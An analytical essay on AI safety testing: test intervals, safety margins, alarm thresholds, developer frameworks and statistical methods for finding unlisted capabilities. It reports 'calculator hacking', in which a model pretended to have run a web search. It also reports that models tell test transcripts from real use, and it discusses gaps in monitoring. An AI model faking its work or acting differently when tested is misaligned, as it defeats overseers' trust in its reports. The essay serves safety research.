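The response time has to include the wait for a test result. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). If the result takes two months, the margin grows from 14 to 16 months.

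Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older models' results to fit a formula that predicts, from benchmark scores, how much a new model would help an attacker. The developer would then run the slow studies only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set limit, which would make frequent testing practical. But the formula would be least reliable for a model that has jumped ahead of its predecessors, and the largest part of the margin is meant to cover such jumps.

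### How often a jump falls between tests

A developer who ignored jumps would need a margin of only seven months, and most of the time that would be enough. To see how often it would fail, consider the five months from one test to the point where the developer has responded to the next. If jumps come at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* months is

1 − e<sup>−*λt*/12</sup>.

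With one jump every two years (*λ* = 0.5), the chance is 19 per cent. Testing every month shortens the exposed period to three months and lowers the chance to 12 per cent. It also shortens the margin by two months.

| Time between tests | Exposed period | One jump every four years | One every two years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8 months | 15% | 28% | 49% |
| Three months | 5 months | 10% | 19% | 34% |
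| One month | 3 months | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| Continuous testing | 2 months | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The risk is nearly proportional to the rate of jumps. Testing more often helps less and less, because safeguards still take two months to put in place. A developer that already tests monthly would gain as much by responding a month sooner as by testing continuously.

Nobody knows the rate of jumps to within a factor of two. If someone saw one jump in two years of watching, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from one in about 80 years to nearly three a year.

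Jumps come with new models or new methods, so a developer that tests on fixed dates could test the same model twice and then start using a much better one the following week. It makes more sense to test at set points in each training run, and to test on a regular schedule for improvements made after training.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that a model will become dangerous before the next chance to act. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, such as a delayed release, and *M* the cost of a miss. If the developer acts, it pays *F* for nothing with probability 1 − *p*. If it waits, it causes a loss of *M* with probability *p*. Acting is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

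*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If a miss does 10 times as much harm, the threshold is 9 per cent, and if it does 1,000 times as much, 0.1 per cent. The American officials who ordered swine flu vaccine in 1976 faced the same kind of calculation.

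This assumes the safeguards work. If they prevent the harm only half the time, acting is worth less, so the threshold rises from 2 per cent to about 4. Each response also has its own threshold. An extra round of tests costs far less than a halt in training, so a much smaller risk justifies it.

The rule can also set the allowance for a jump. Suppose half of all jumps are larger than seven months, and a model is just below the warning threshold. With one jump every two years, there is about a 10 per cent chance of a jump too large for the 14-month margin during the five exposed months. To bring that down to the 2 per cent limit, the allowance would have to cover about nine jumps in ten. Nobody has seen enough jumps to say how large that allowance would be. If jump sizes followed an exponential distribution with a median of seven months, it would be about 24 months, and the whole margin would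 be 31. Monthly testing would reduce the margin to about 23 months, a larger reduction than the simple sum gives.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm. They recommend studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement in what an attacker can do. Their recommended significance level allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the two kinds of error are equally likely. If a miss is really 50 times as bad, it would be better to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

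### What a clean record proves

A developer that has released 20 models without a dangerous surprise can't conclude from that record alone that such surprises are rare. If each model had a chance *r* of producing one, the probability of a clean record would be (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>. That is still 5 per cent when *r* is 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record rules out only rates above about one in seven. The true rate may be far lower, but to bring the bound below 2 per cent, the developer would need 149 models in a row without a surprise.

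The 14 per cent bound is too low if the 20 models are not independent or if the developer misses some surprises. If the models are variants of five underlying models and share their abilities, the bound rises to 45 per cent. If the 20 models are independent but the developer notices only half of the surprises, it is 28 per cent. These bounds are high enough that a clean record is a poor reason to ignore a warning.

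### From fixed numbers to judgement

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Early versions included numbers, which we can convert into months if we assume effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example.

| Early rule | Equivalent in months |
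|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: test at every doubling of effective compute | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, 2024: test at every fourfold increase | 7.6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: test at every sixfold increase | 9.8 |
| Anthropic, 2023: keep a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold | 9.8 |

Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for tests every three months to catch improvements made after training. Three months between tests and two months to respond would have left about five months of the policy's buffer to cover both poor elicitation and jumps in capability, compared with nine in the illustrative margin.

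In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing is "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". That is true, but the developer still has to leave some buffer. An openly uncertain figure would have been more useful than none, because outsiders can't check whether an unstated buffer is adequate.

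Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

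Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so outsiders may be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next one appears. The policy has no numerical safety margin, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

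Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if models could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. The speed must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Because this second threshold is a rate, models will have been improving at the faster pace for some time before anyone has measured a doubling. Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, which would serve as warning thresholds.

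Google has moved in that direction. Its 2025 frameworks provided for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company added tracked levels below its critical ones for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for these weapons. Having both levels is closer to the arrangement described here than a single danger line, if the tracked level is low enough to leave time to respond.

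The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both testing frequency and safety margins but leaves most of the numbers to the companies. Developers that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to define trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments and to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. They also have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A regulator could ask them to state the margin in the same units as test results, listing separately the assumed interval between tests, response time, elicitation shortfall and jump in capability, and then compare each assumption with what happened.

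### An alarm that came with the danger

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

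In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model, Astra. It slowed the release while it gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. OpenAI was right to slow the release before it was sure. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should have done so even if it thought the model was 95 per cent likely to be below the threshold.

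But the warning concerned a model that already existed and turned out to be above the Critical threshold. OpenAI had a few weeks' notice before the rating was confirmed, but none before the ability appeared. Its earlier High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol was a warning of a sort, but the definitions of High and Critical don't specify how many months of progress separate them. OpenAI could estimate that gap now by running the same tests on both models and the versions in between.

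### Months may be the wrong unit

A month of trend is a fixed amount of progress only while the trend lasts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the April 2024 acceleration in its capability index at 90 per cent. If *g* is the current rate of progress divided by the old one, the margin in months of the old trend becomes

*g* × (test interval + response time) + elicitation shortfall + allowance for a jump.

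With *g* = 1.9, the margin rises from 14 months to 18.5. To keep it at 14, a developer would have to cut the test interval and response time from a combined five months to about two and a half.

A recent change in OpenAI's training loss is much larger. The company published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, measured before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Putting *g* = 7 in the formula gives a margin of 44 months, but this is not a literal estimate, because loss is not the same as ability.

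OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

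Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning can have a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 11 months apart, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An alarm based on loss alone would have missed the difference. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, or to spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

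Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its measured loss could be very high, because it would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider agreement.

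These are good reasons not to use loss as the alarm, but loss could still help developers decide when to test. If loss is unexpectedly low before reinforcement learning begins, the finished model may be stronger than planned, and the developer could test earlier. The margin between the alarm and danger should be measured by performance on the dangerous task, such as the share of software flaws a model can exploit.

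Keeping a margin between the alarm and the danger requires tests hard enough to measure it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it was less confident in its assessment of an internal model, called Model 2, than in earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, describes the same problem across the industry. Companies justify a release partly by arguing that a model's abilities are below some level, and a test that every model passes cannot support that argument. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead, which cannot run out in the same way. Until a developer has a harder test, it is safer to assume that no margin is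 left.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

If a developer's risk estimates are accurate, 49 out of 50 alarms raised at a 2 per cent risk will be false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. Suppose a narrow margin would catch 80 per cent of dangers, and staff respond to every alarm. A wide margin would catch 98 per cent, but it produces so many alarms that staff ignore a quarter of them. The wide margin then stops only about 74 per cent of dangers, fewer than the narrow one.

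Safeguards can also disrupt customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. This can affect long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. A customer who loses a night's work this way has a reason to switch to a less careful developer.

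It is also hard to tell which alarms were false, as it was with past alarms about health and the environment. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the danger may never have existed, or the safeguards may have worked.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

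The best approach is to keep the first response small. Crossing the warning threshold could start deeper tests and work on safeguards without interrupting customers. A second alarm, nearer the danger threshold, could bring in access limits or a pause. Measures that expire unless someone renews them also reduce the disruption from a false alarm. If developers recorded every alarm, the probability they gave it and what they later found, they could check whether about 2 per cent of the risks they rated at 2 per cent turned out to be real.

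### Models at work before release

All these calculations fail if the developer tests only before release, because employees may have been using the model for months by then. A model that helps with AI research can affect later models without ever reaching a customer, and someone could steal its weights. When Anthropic reported on Model 2 in August, it had no plans to release the model. If a developer first tests a model after two months of internal use, the margin should include those two months, which raises it from 14 months to 16.

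Anthropic now reviews models before it uses them internally. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the first day of use, so a slow assessment delays the public warning.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development starting at the Critical level. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for each stage. Models under research stay in isolated environments, those in internal use undergo alignment tests and close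 monitoring, and those on general release have protections against misuse.

Outside evaluators could check whether a company's alarms come early enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, that are starting to work inside the company. Anthropic plans something similar, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee the AI's actions and how they divide their computing power.

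Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company could protect such secrets and still publish the dates when it began training a model, first tested it and first used it internally. Outsiders could work out the test interval and the response time from those dates.

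## How can tests find capabilities that nobody has listed?

A warning threshold is a point on a measurement scale, so it offers no protection against an ability that nobody measures. A developer could keep a generous safety margin in hacking and biology and still release a model with some other dangerous ability that no test covered. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Testers can search more widely, and they can use what they have already found to estimate how many capabilities remain undiscovered.

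### Asking people and models to explore

The simplest method is to let curious people try things, which is how researchers learned that Veo 3 could solve mazes. Companies also hire experts for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce something harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. They recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. If novices succeed only with the model's help, the combination has a new ability, even if the model fails alone.

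Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the job of exploring to a language model. One model, the "scientist", repeatedly tests another, the "subject":

1. The scientist looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and a scoring method written as computer code.
2. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
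3. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success goes on record as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. People who checked the results considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic marking, which was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, which is a drawback because a surprising new ability may well show up first on one of these.

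About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete. The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist and GPT-4o the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Using several models as scientists would therefore widen the search. But all the tasks were single exchanges of text, which would not reveal an ability that takes hours of work with tools, such as breaking into a network.

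### Estimating what is left

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a similar problem as codebreakers at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), and Good published their method in 1953. Suppose testers record 200 things they have seen a model do and sort them into kinds, and 14 of those kinds occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations = 14/200 = 7%.

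This works because an observation that was the only one of its kind would have been new if it had come last. That is true of 14 of the 200 observations. Each of the other 186 would have repeated a kind already seen.

The 7 per cent could come from one fairly common kind of behaviour or from a thousand very rare ones. Statisticians can also estimate the number of unseen kinds. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the rare words in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that he didn't use in them.

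A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, only that an estimate from 200 observations is within 36 percentage points of the truth. The typical error is much smaller, perhaps two or three points, but guaranteeing an error of at most two points would take about 64,000 observations.

Software testers can easily collect that many. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzers, which are programs that test software with huge numbers of semi-random inputs. In 12 hours a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on a widely used image-processing library. It found 447 paths through the code that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a first crash would have counted as a new path, so these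 figures were upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash it.

The limits apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and an attacker might write one that it can't generate. Böhme also used past discoveries to forecast how much of the code the fuzzer would reach. Ten minutes into the run, it had reached 70.5 per cent, and he forecast that it would reach 71.7 per cent after another five minutes. It reached 83.3 per cent, because the fuzzer adapts its search to what it finds.

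### From software to AI models

A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops once it looks low enough may have stopped during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks.

Their method works like a gambler repeatedly betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. Each session without such a failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is 10 per cent or more, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. A developer who stops testing when the money reaches that level can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 10 per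 cent. The full method averages over many gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts.

The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, after a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent, largely because the true chance fell slowly. Even then, a product with 1,000 sessions a day could have almost 100 sessions on its first day with a kind of failure that nobody saw in testing. The method also counts trivial and catastrophic failures equally.

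Fully checking every session is expensive, so Li, Hays and colleagues also tried using a cheaper, less reliable judge and checking a random sample of its decisions. This reduced the fully checked sessions to 896 but raised the total to 8,943. That would suit a developer who can run a model cheaply but has few experts to check the results.

The statistics applied to these failures can also be applied to what a model knows. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked GPT-4o 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. It named 702 different genuine theorems, and a more stable version of the Good–Turing method gave an estimate of 1,189 for the total it could name. The older GPT-3.5 named 868, but its estimated total was only 1,064, because fewer of its answers suggested that it could name many more. In most of their experiments, models showed between 20 and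 50 per cent of their estimated knowledge.

The researchers checked the method by hiding some of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. The published totals assume a hundred times as many further answers, so they are much less certain. Naming a theorem is also easier than using it in a proof. And the method covers only what somebody has decided to count, so listing theorems would never reveal that a model can design proteins.

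### Do the tests resemble real use?

All these estimates assume that people will use the model much as the testers did. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a known difference. If coding tasks are twice as common in the tests as in real use, their method counts each new coding failure as half a failure. But nobody can correct for an unknown use, such as one that becomes possible when a customer connects the model to a new tool. Even a situation that came up once in testing may be poorly understood, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations that were tested too few times.

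OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated audit then looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, so OpenAI could have known about this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

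The replays also estimated how often known kinds of misbehaviour would occur. When the frequency changed substantially between models, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The main cause was that the replay system did not match the real product closely enough, while changes in what people asked mattered less.

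Models may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

Replaying old conversations with a new model works less well for finding new abilities than for finding new misbehaviour. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so conversations with the old model will contain few requests that only the new one could fulfil. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not bring out risks from new features. Replays can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

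### Testing general skills

Developers can measure a model's general skills and infer what else it can probably do, instead of searching for each ability. A model that does well on many kinds of programming task can probably do others that nobody has tested. Psychologists reason similarly when they infer a general trait from many imperfect tests.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied this approach to scores from a public leaderboard. Earlier methods tended to find one dominant factor that mostly reflected model size, so developers could learn little from it except that larger models are usually better. Kearns separated size from skills and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods like that of Ruan and colleagues.

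However, general measures miss any skill that none of the benchmarks require. Faults in the benchmarks, such as leaked questions or mistakes in the answer key, also distort them. They are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a model does much better on one benchmark than its other scores predict, testers could explore related tasks. For example, they could test hacking if a model has become much better at programming.

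### Releasing in stages and watching what happens

Users make many discoveries after a release. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, according to CFG. Two researchers later found that when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute".

A staged release limits how many people have access while the developer is still learning what a model can do. Suppose the first 10,000 users each have five conversations a day, or 350,000 in total over a week. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations then has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once that week, while one that occurs once in 10 million has about a 3 per cent chance. The first users also need to be varied. The organisations that received Mythos Preview first were using it to repair software, so they were unlikely to discover what it could do in a biology laboratory. A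 developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model after an unpleasant discovery.

Someone also has to notice what users discover. OpenAI can repeat its pre-release measurements on real conversations after release and compare the results with its forecasts. Its audit of GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that picks out unusual actions by AI agents for people to review, without a list of what counts as misbehaviour. The researchers judge it by how many actions a reviewer has to examine before finding a real problem. A system like this could also reveal unexpected abilities if reviewers recorded them too.

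Monitoring has large gaps. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT data that excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove many of the settings where people use models for professional work. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor how they use it.

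Incident reports can fill some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers would not have to report a dangerous ability under this rule if nobody had yet misused it. They could also pay users who report abilities missing from a model's system card, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Somebody would have to compare the reports, which nobody did early enough with thalidomide.

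### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

CFG argues that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model that lies in one test out of a hundred can lie, but if it lies in none, the testers have learned only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. CFG quotes the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as saying that evaluations alone are "not sufficient" to ensure safety and that it will not designate any AI system as "safe".

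This is correct, but negative results are still informative. If the hundred situations are a random sample of some defined kind of use, and the model lies in none of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that it lies less than about 3 per cent of the time in that kind of use. For a named behaviour, the method of Jones and colleagues can extend such a result to many more queries than anyone has tested.

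A negative result is most useful when it comes with a description of the search. No test can prove that a model is unable to attack a power station. But suppose five experts spent a month and $100,000 worth of computing, using the best tools available, and failed to get the model to complete any of 50 simulated attacks. An amateur with less money and time would probably fail too, though a government with a larger team might succeed. The result also needs a date, because it may no longer hold once somebody publishes a better prompt or the developer gives the model a new tool.

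These limits are weakest for abilities that nobody has listed. Testers can estimate how often new abilities will appear, but not how dangerous they will be. CFG therefore recommends measures that do not depend only on testing for capabilities, including legal liability, controls on computer hardware and internationally supervised research facilities. Liability, for example, can make a developer pay for harm from an ability even if nobody thought to test for it.
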